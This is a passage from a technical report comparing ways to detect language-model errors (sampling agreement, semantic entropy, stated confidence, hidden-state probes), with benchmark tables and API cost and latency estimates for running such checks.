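A model rarely gives its alternative answers at low temperatures, while at very high temperatures its answers can vary even on questions it usually gets right. In most experiments, temperatures of about 1 or slightly higher have worked best.

In the function-calling study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 increased the AUROC by up to 0.04, but higher temperatures reversed the gain. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.70 at 1 and 0.77 at 1.4. Farquhar and colleagues, however, did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings.

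Customers of the newest closed models cannot choose the temperature, but they could get more variety by rephrasing the question for each sample. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this extension but did not test it. Rephrasing may slightly change the question's meaning, so it is important to check that the answers are still comparable.

### Exact match or meaning match

If answers are numbers, multiple-choice letters or short names, you can compare them as strings and skip the entailment model. It helps to ask for a brief answer in a fixed format and to ignore differences in capitals and punctuation.

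Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared agreement by exact match with agreement by meaning on short factual questions, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.791 for exact match and 0.793 for meaning. This difference is too small to justify running an entailment model on questions like these.

Exact matching is much less useful for sentence-length answers. Bouchard and Chauhan compared several ways of scoring agreement among 15 samples on six question sets. Among the methods that needed only text, those that used an entailment model were usually the best. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against using an entailment model when users need a fast response, and suggest quicker text comparisons instead.

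Grouping by meaning can also cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples answered "1998" while others answered "1 October 1998". The entailment model put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. Questions with several correct answers cause the same problem. If you ask for a river in France, "the Loire" and "the Rhône" are both right, but sampling both increases the entropy. A more specific question, or a grouping prompt that describes which differences matter, can reduce these false alarms.

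### Sampling from reasoning models

A reasoning model produces new hidden reasoning for every sample. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, ten samples take 20,200 tokens, compared with 200 for a model that answers directly.

Each sample needs its own reasoning, even though this takes more computation, because final answers sampled after the same reasoning would almost always agree.

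Extra samples may be more useful for collecting verbalized confidence than for measuring agreement. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that both methods improved as the number of samples increased, but agreement was consistently worse. If you are already drawing several samples, it makes sense to ask for a confidence score with each one, since that adds only a few tokens.

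Sampling may also reveal less as models improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) studies a related technique, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one to improve accuracy. It recommends using the technique only for difficult problems, because frontier models reliably solve many easier ones on the first try.

### Fewer samples with a Bayesian estimator

Ciosek and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using a Bayesian estimator of the entropy. Counting answers gives an entropy estimate of 0 after two matching samples. The Bayesian estimator instead starts with a prior, an assumption about how likely different distributions of answers are, and updates it with each sample.

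In the simplest version, you assume that the question has K possible meanings and that all ways of dividing the probability among them are equally likely. After N samples, with c(k) of them in group k, the expected entropy is

E[H] = h(K + N) − Σ [(1 + c(k)) / (K + N)] · h(1 + c(k)),

where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With three possible meanings and two matching samples, this gives

h(5) − (3/5) h(3) − (1/5) h(1) − (1/5) h(1) = 2.28 − 1.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.78.

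If ten samples match, the expected entropy falls to 0.47. The estimator therefore gives different values for two matching samples and ten, while counting gives an entropy of 0 for both.

The full version improves on counting by using a separate set of 200 prompts to estimate how many meanings to expect, and by using the probability the model gave each sampled answer. If one answer had a probability of 0.9, the model must give that meaning at least 90% of the time, so the entropy is low. Even a single sample is therefore useful, whereas counting always gives an entropy of 0 for one sample. The table shows the average AUROC across the three models and four question sets.

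| Samples | Counting | Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The estimator can also adjust the number of samples for each question by sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy falls below a set level. Difficult questions therefore get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues report that it needs 41% fewer generations on average, about six instead of ten, to match the performance of ordinary semantic entropy.

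To set up the estimator, Ciosek and colleagues generated 100 answers for each of the 200 prompts, or 20,000 in total. The estimator saves about four generations per question, so it would take almost 5,000 questions to offset those 20,000, although fewer answers per prompt might be enough for setup.

The full version also needs token probabilities, so customers of the newest closed models cannot use it. The version that only counts answers works with text alone, but Ciosek and colleagues say the probabilities are key to good results.

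### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang avoid repeated sampling entirely. They generate one answer by always taking the most probable token, then look at how the model distributed its probability at the first meaningful token of the answer, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

confidence = 1 − H / log 100,

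where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. If one token has all the probability, the score is 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.90/4.61, or about 0.80. Scores can therefore be high even when the model is fairly uncertain, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss most errors.

Gabriel and Wang tested the method on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of trivia and factual questions. The table shows the average AUROC for the three models.

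| Signal | Generations | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement by meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement by exact match | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did slightly better than agreement by meaning, with one-eleventh of the generations. Its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly equal. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and sampling might have done better at 1 or higher. Combining the two signals raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same errors.

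First-token confidence fails when different answers start with the same token. If a model would name James Monroe half the time and James Madison the other half, almost all the probability at the first token could be on "James", and the score would be close to 1. The method is also untested on long answers, larger models and closed models.

This method needs logprobs, so it is mainly an option for developers and hosts of open models. Customers of older closed models that still return logprobs may get far fewer than 100 alternatives per token, and Gabriel and Wang did not test shorter lists. Hidden reasoning makes the score less useful, as it does with other token probabilities.

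Hosts can also replace sampling with the semantic entropy probes described earlier.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. But Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

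In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) classed an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then tested how well different signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from the remaining, inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two question sets.

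| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was certain to do badly on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their consistency. It can score below 0.5, since repeated samples for a question the model answered correctly sometimes differ in wording enough to look like disagreement, or include wrong answers. The results for the other signals are more informative. Token probabilities did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors, so they are not a reliable backup for sampling. Probes also did worse on these errors, but still detected many of them.

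A higher temperature does not eliminate hallucinations with low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) still found them at a temperature of 1, though fewer than at 0.5.

This limit matters more for larger models. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. To use invented numbers, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 60 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions and a large model makes 90 and 60, detecting every inconsistent error would catch 83% of the small model's errors but only 60% of the large model's.

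A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe on the original model. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

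Customers of closed APIs could try a simpler version by asking a model from another vendor the same question and flagging the answer if the two answers disagree. Tan and colleagues did not test this. If the second model is weaker, its mistakes will cause many of the disagreements, so it is worth measuring the false-alarm rate on labelled answers first.

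## Comparing accuracy at measured cost

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from separate experiments, each with its own models, questions and prompts, so they do not show which signal is best. Li and colleagues built the OpenHalDet benchmark to compare 16 detectors on the same answers. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters produced these answers, responding to questions from 17 data sets that cover trivia, maths, science, code, summaries and calls to software tools. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with reference answers. The sampling methods used five samples at temperature 1, and the probes were trained on 60% of each data set.

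### Accuracy on open models

The table shows the average AUROC over all the data sets.

| Detector | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of black-box detectors | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average of gray-box detectors | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average of white-box detectors | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
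| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CCS (trained without labels) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

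The white-box group mixes very different methods, so access to hidden states can help even though it seems hardly to help on average. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, learns from answers marked correct or wrong. So does MIND in this benchmark, although it was designed to create its own labels. On each of the four models, the better of these two probes beat the best sampling method by 6 to 11 points (0.06 to 0.11). CCS also reads hidden states, but it learns without correctness labels and did about as badly as stated confidence.

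Semantic entropy did much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where its average AUROC was 0.79. Li and colleagues used half as many samples and a different entailment model, but it may matter more that they weighted each sample by the probability of its whole text. Suppose two samples disagree and have log-probabilities of −10 and −15. Their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the entropy is 0.04, which suggests near certainty. Weighting the samples equally would give 0.69. Long answers easily differ this much in probability. On GSM8K, where models write out their working, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, while comparing the wording of the same samples scored 0.66 to 0.72. The table therefore probably understates how well semantic entropy can detect errors.

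Li and colleagues decide whether a high score means "wrong" or "correct" after looking at the test answers, which makes weak detectors look slightly better than they are. An AUROC of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.60. This hardly matters on large data sets, but the 3B model had only 33 usable answers on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and a signal with no information could easily score 0.40 or 0.60 there. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.78 on those 33 answers (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.94) and 0.83 on 1,964 trivia answers (0.81 to 0.84).

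The best signal also depends on the task. For tool calls, SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 and stated confidence 0.50 to 0.69. On trivia, SelfCheckGPT was within 0.04 of SAPLMA on all four models. On maths problems with the 14B Qwen model, comparing the wording of the samples scored 0.82 and SAPLMA 0.77. One-sentence summaries were hard for every detector, and SAPLMA scored only 0.57 to 0.67.

Li and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on seven of the data sets. The table averages the results over those seven sets for all three Llama models.

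| Detector | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Stated confidence improved with model size and overtook sampling on the largest model. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that sampling misses a larger share of larger models' errors. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model family and two of the seven sets are small collections of programming problems.

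### What each signal cost

To measure cost, Li and colleagues ran the detectors on the 3B Llama model with up to 100 examples from each of four data sets: science questions, conversations, grade-school maths and programming. The times in the table, in seconds, include preparing the signal, any training the method needs, and scoring. The last two columns give the AUROC from this timing run and the average AUROC for the same four data sets in the full benchmark.

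| Detector | Seconds per 100 examples | Extra tokens per answer | AUROC, timing run | AUROC, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 4.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| PRISM (probe) | 4.8 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MIND (probe) | 84.3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 173.9 | 68.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
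| SAR (five samples) | 5.1 | 224.3 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Comparing the wording of five samples | 435.3 | 224.3 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 441.1 | 224.3 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224.3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 452.9 | 224.3 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Most of the five-sample methods took 434 to 444 seconds, or about 4.4 seconds per answer. That is about 40 times as long as stated confidence and 95 times as long as SAPLMA. Generating the samples took almost all of that time, and scoring took at most about a tenth of a second per answer. The ratios would change on other hardware, or if the server generated the samples in parallel. The token counts are easier to apply to other setups. Five samples required about 224 extra output tokens, compared with three for a stated confidence score.

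Three of the times are misleading. SAR weights the uncertainty of each sample by how similar it is in meaning to the others. It needs the same five samples as the other sampling methods, so it cannot take only 5.1 seconds. That figure probably covers only scoring samples saved from an earlier run, and the real total would be about 440 seconds.

The semantic entropy probe's 453 seconds include sampling answers to make the training labels, which an operator does once. Scoring a new answer with the finished probe took 0.87 milliseconds.

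P(True) took 174 seconds because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens of assessment before its verdict. Prompting for a single word would take about as long as stated confidence.

The probe times also leave out the cost of labelling the training answers.

### Why the probes did badly in the timing run

In the timing results, SelfCheckGPT, which relies on sampling, takes longer than SAPLMA but is much more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.58. In the full benchmark, however, SAPLMA is slightly more accurate on the same data sets, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.69.

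The likely reason is a shortage of labels. Li and colleagues split the examples 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, so with 100 examples a probe had about 60 labelled answers to learn from. SAPLMA is a neural network with two hidden layers that reads thousands of numbers per answer, and it can easily learn accidental patterns from so few examples. Its AUROC was 14 points lower than in the full benchmark, and MIND's was 10 points lower. PRISM, which reads the hidden states after a prompt about whether the answer is true, lost only 2 points, so a shortage of labels harms some probes more than others.

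The timing run also had only about 20 test answers per data set. An AUROC averaged over four sets this small can easily be 0.07 too high or too low by chance, and choosing the direction of each score after seeing the results raises the AUROC. The detectors in the table that need no training scored 4 to 14 points higher in the timing run than in the full benchmark. The same effect should have raised the probes' scores, so the shortage of labels may have lowered those scores by more than the observed drop.

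The cost figures come from the timing run and the accuracy figures from the full benchmark. Neither measures how many labels a probe needs to outperform sampling. A team with only 60 labelled answers should not expect a probe to do so.

### Scoring questions instead of answers

Yang and colleagues compared how well the signals predict a model's success rate on each question, again measured from 100 sampled answers. The models stated their confidence before answering. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. "Ten samples" means the share of ten answers that agree with the most common one.

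| Model | Signal | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.267 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| | Probe | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| | Ten samples | 0.112 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.225 |
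| Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.409 | 0.126 | 0.272 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| | Probe | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| | Ten samples | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.128 | 0.092 | 0.166 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated confidence | 0.120 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
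| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| | Probe | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| | Ten samples | 0.138 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.107 |

MATH and AIME are harder maths problems than GSM8K, and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions.

Yang and colleagues compare stated confidence, P(True) and probes in their main comparison. The probe was best on all seven sets for Olmo and on five of seven for Qwen3. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was best on all seven, though on TriviaQA and SimpleQA it beat the probe only after recalibration.

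Agreement among ten samples beat every other signal on GSM8K for all three models, but it did badly on SimpleQA. On GPQA with Olmo, it did worse than random numbers, which scored 0.213. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the probe and the recalibrated scores used labelled questions and the agreement scores did not. Taking more samples does not solve the problem either. On TriviaQA with gpt-oss-20b, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 with five samples to 0.141 with 20, because agreement can be high when the most common answer is wrong.

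In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the model stated its confidence as a number only, which took about three tokens. Yang and colleagues asked the models to reason about their uncertainty first, which took roughly as many tokens as answering the question. This extra reasoning may help to explain gpt-oss-20b's good results, since it is a reasoning model. But it is not enough on its own, because Olmo scored poorly with the same prompt, as did Qwen3, which ran with its reasoning mode off. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help any of the models on trivia.

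A probe on the question takes less compute than generating a single token. If getting a model's stated confidence takes as much compute as getting an answer, a probe is the better way to decide whether a cheap model should answer at all, even where the probe is slightly less accurate.

### Recalibration on questions the model rarely gets right

The biggest improvements in the table come from recalibrating stated confidence on SimpleQA. For Qwen3, the Brier score fell from 0.467 to 0.027, though this may not mean that recalibration turned a useless signal into a good one.

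However, Qwen3 answers only 3.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its original score of 0.467 is about what a model would get by stating 70% confidence every time. Stating 3.1% every time would give a score of at most 0.031 × 0.969, or 0.030. The recalibrated score of 0.027 is hardly better, and the constant forecast may do just as well.

The rankings support this explanation. The rank correlation between Qwen3's stated confidence and its success rate on SimpleQA was 0.02 before recalibration and 0.04 afterwards, so the scores were still almost no help in predicting which questions the model could answer. Recalibration had mainly adjusted them to the model's low overall accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation was 0.33 both before and after, so its scores contained some information about individual questions, but recalibration added none.

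Comparing the methods by rank correlation also changes the results on other sets. On MATH, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a slightly better Brier score than the probe, but the probe ranked the questions better (0.54 compared with 0.36). On GPQA, stated confidence ranked them far better (0.58 compared with 0.21). Rank correlation is the better criterion for a user who wants to flag the riskiest 10% of questions, and Brier score is better for one who needs actual probabilities.

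### Whether hidden states reveal more than the text

A probe can get a high AUROC by picking up a feature visible in the text. If wrong answers in a data set tend to be longer, for example, a probe can learn length. A much simpler classifier that uses only the text would then work as well, without access to the model.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six data sets, using a 70B Llama model for the full comparison and 11 other open models for a smaller one. In four of the data sets, the prompt contains ready-made correct and false answers, so the model never writes its own. The paper includes a baseline that only measures how similar the words of the false answer are to those of the reference answer, with more weight on rare words. This baseline can't be used in deployment because it needs the reference answer, but it shows how much the wording alone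 reveals about which answers are false.

This baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of questions with invented false answers. Two methods that use hidden states reached 1.00, only 0.02 higher. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, measures how hidden states change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

Two supervised probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, held up most consistently under these checks. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions without ready-made answers in the prompt, both had an AUROC of about 0.91 with the 70B model and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. The researchers describe their text baseline as no better than chance on this set, but their main results give it 0.77, and they use that figure when they check the probes, so the probes lead it by about 0.14. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions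 about common misconceptions, SAPLMA led the baseline by 0.06, but DRIFT led by 0.04, less than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set.

A simpler version of DRIFT that joined the hidden states from several layers did as well on average as the full design. Most methods that learn without correctness labels, including MIND in its original form, did much worse than the supervised probes. MIND scored 0.67 on HaluBench and 0.53 on TruthfulQA, compared with averages of 0.74 to 0.76 when Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers. The data sets differ, but labels seem to matter more than the design of the probe.

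Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that detecting errors in RAGTruth's document-based answers is an unsolved problem for methods that read hidden states, but other evidence makes this conclusion look too strong. They say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results include 0.78 for one that compares the hidden states of ten samples. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet, and Rathmayr and colleagues' reader probes scored 0.88 to 0.89 after training on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 responses and tested on the rest, so a shortage of labels could explain much of the difference.

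They also timed the probes on stored hidden states, and SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 0.76 milliseconds per answer in OpenHalDet. Such a small calculation should not take that long, so most of the 111 milliseconds probably went on handling the stored data. A host should time a probe in its own serving software before relying on either number.

### Probes on long reasoning

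Reasoning models write thousands of words before answering, which gives a text classifier much more text to use. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard maths problems using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe reads hidden states from two layers at each step of the reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

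The competing classifier uses eleven features of the reasoning text and no hidden states. The features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Text features AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The probe's advantage was larger than chance would explain but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the AUROC, so the hidden states did contain some information that the text features lacked. A host of an open reasoning model could start with the text features, which need labelled answers but no changes to the serving software. Customers of the newest closed models cannot use this method because they do not receive the full reasoning.

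The same probe also missed many errors at a threshold of 50%. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from different points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. When a single step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded, the 8B model's probe still assigned the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being correct in 81% of cases, compared with 47% when the model could still have recovered at every point. The probe was well calibrated overall because most of the answers were correct. However, these misses make 50% a poor threshold for this kind of probe.

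The probes were also poor at finding the step where the reasoning went wrong. No single probe was more accurate than a rule that always guesses a late step based on the length of the reasoning.

### Probes on every token of a long answer

Most of the results above use one label for a whole answer, so they do not show which part of a long answer to distrust.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token of a model's answer. They focused on invented names, dates and citations because it is clear which tokens belong to them. To create training labels, they had a language model with web search check these details in long answers and mark the invented ones. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

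A token-level probe also flags possible errors sooner. It scores each token as the model writes it, so an application can highlight a doubtful name while the rest of the answer is still appearing. Farquhar and colleagues' claim-by-claim method can start only once the text is finished. The probe's main limitation is that it is trained to detect invented details, so it may miss a false claim that contains only real names and dates.

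### No three-way comparison on closed models

Li and colleagues, Hussain and Kantarcioglu, Yang and colleagues, and Subhnil and colleagues all tested only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues note that their benchmark does not cover closed models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the same of proprietary APIs.

Outsiders cannot fill this gap because, on a closed model, they can compare stated confidence with sampling but only the developer can add a probe.

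Results from open models may not show which signal would work best for the developer of a closed model, because the order can change a lot even between two open models. Stated confidence was the best of Yang and colleagues' three main signals for gpt-oss-20b, but for Qwen3-8B its uncorrected scores were worse than random numbers on three of the seven question sets.

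## Working out price and delay, and staging the checks

Outsiders cannot compare all three signals on a closed model, but they can work out what a check would cost from providers' published prices. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

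### One query at list prices

Take a query with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and assume for now that the model writes no hidden reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 it costs

1,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 500 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.008 + $0.020 = $0.028.

Asking for a confidence score in the same reply adds about ten output tokens, or $0.0004. The words that request the score add perhaps 40 input tokens, another $0.0003.

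A separate confidence call costs far more because the model has to reread the question and answer. Together with a short instruction, they come to about 1,550 input tokens, which cost $0.0124. The ten-token reply brings the total to $0.0128. If the model reasons for 300 tokens before stating its confidence, the call costs $0.0248, nearly as much as the original query.

Ten more samples cost ten times the original query, or $0.28.

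| Check | Extra cost per query | Extra cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the same reply | $0.0004 | $400 |
| Separate confidence call, no reasoning | $0.0128 | $12,800 |
| Separate confidence call, 300 reasoning tokens | $0.0248 | $24,800 |
| Ten samples, cached prompt | $0.204 | $204,000 |
| Ten samples | $0.28 | $280,000 |

For comparison, the million original queries cost $28,000.

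The sampling figures leave out grouping the answers, which is cheap if a small model does it. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Checking entailment in both directions for 22 comparisons takes 44 calls of about 1,100 tokens each, which cost about half a cent in total if the model writes no reasoning.

### Caching the prompt

All ten samples start from the same prompt, so the provider can cache it and reuse the work of reading it. On Claude Fable 5.2, storing a prompt for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens instead of the usual $8, and reading it back costs $0.20. In the example, storing the prompt adds $0.002 to the original query. Prompt input for the ten samples then costs $0.002 instead of $0.08, and their output costs $0.20, which brings the total for the check to $0.204. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million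 tokens, so the same check costs $0.206.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets out some rules that can cancel the saving:

- The prompt must have at least 512 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2. The API processes shorter prompts without caching and returns no error, so you have to look at the token counts in the response to see whether caching worked.
- Other requests can use a stored prompt only after the first response has started. If you send the original query and ten samples at the same moment, none of them finds a stored prompt. If all eleven also ask the API to store it, each probably pays the higher storage price, and the check costs $0.302 instead of $0.28.
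- The five minutes run from the start of the request that stored or last read the prompt, including the time the model spends writing.
- A change of effort level between requests can make the stored prompt unusable.

The simplest solution is to request the samples once the original answer has begun to appear. You can also store the prompt in advance. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends doing this by sending a request with the output limit set to zero, for example while the user is still typing. This works only for the parts of the prompt you already have, such as the instructions and a long document.

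Caching saves 27% here because output makes up most of the price. It saves much more when the samples are short. If you ask for the key fact in 20 tokens, ten samples cost $0.088 without caching and $0.012 with it. The request for a short answer must come after the cached part of the prompt, because any change to that part prevents reuse.

### Reasoning tokens

Those short samples are cheap only if the model doesn't reason. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, whether or not the customer sees it. In a usage example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning.

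Suppose the model in the budget writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before its 500-token answer. The query now costs $0.108 and ten samples cost $1.08, or $1.08 million for a million queries. Caching still saves $0.076, which is now 7% of the price. Asking for ten-token answers would not help much either, because each sample would still include $0.08 of reasoning.

Easy questions can also incur this cost. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models use an average of hundreds of tokens on questions such as the capital of Australia. Asking for a confidence score in the same reply still adds only about $0.0004, because the model can base the score on reasoning you have already paid for.

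Customers can measure all of this before choosing a method. Anthropic's API reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, so they can run a few hundred real queries and use the average in their budget. If the average is too high, they can lower the effort level, but they then need to set the error threshold again.

### Cheaper service when nobody is waiting

Many checks can run when no user is waiting. A company might review yesterday's answers overnight, or sample thousands of answers to choose a threshold. Providers charge less for such work if the customer accepts a delay.

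According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, requests sent as a batch cost half the usual price. Most batches finish within an hour, and requests not started within 24 hours expire without charge. A batch can contain up to 100,000 requests, enough to draw ten samples for each of 10,000 answers, which would cost $1,400 instead of $2,800. Batches also have their own rate limits, so they don't count against the limits for live traffic.

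OpenAI introduced two other options in public beta on 17 November 2026. Customers can allow two hours for a response and pay 30% less, or eight hours and pay 40% less. OpenAI also charges half price for batches on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and lists a half-price rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Faster service costs more. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

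| Service | Price of ten samples | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic batch | $0.14 | usually under an hour, at most 24 hours |
| OpenAI, eight-hour window | $0.168 | up to eight hours |
| OpenAI, two-hour window | $0.196 | up to two hours |
| Standard | $0.28 | seconds |
| Anthropic fast mode | $0.56 | seconds, with faster writing |
| OpenAI Ultrafast | $0.84, then $1.68 from March 2027 | seconds, with the fastest writing |

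Caching also works with batches, but Anthropic does not guarantee it, because the requests in a batch run at the same time and in any order. Its customers typically reuse a stored prompt for 30% to 98% of requests. Ten batched samples in the example would cost $0.135 at the 30% rate and $0.102 at the 98% rate.

Samples drawn in fast mode to check a standard-speed answer cannot reuse the prompt that the original query stored, so they have to store their own copy.

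### When each warning arrives

The table below uses invented but plausible speeds. The model reads the prompt in one second, then writes 50 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes 11 seconds. One call in twenty takes longer than 20 seconds.

| Signal | When the warning arrives | Seconds after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the question | before the first token of the answer | 1 |
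| Probe on every token | while the model writes | 1 to 11 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | as the answer ends | 11 |
| Confidence in the same reply | just after the answer | 11.2 |
| Separate confidence call, no reasoning | after a second call | 12.2 |
| Separate confidence call, 300 reasoning tokens | after a second call | 18.2 |
| Ten samples, sent with the question | after the slowest sample | about 20 |
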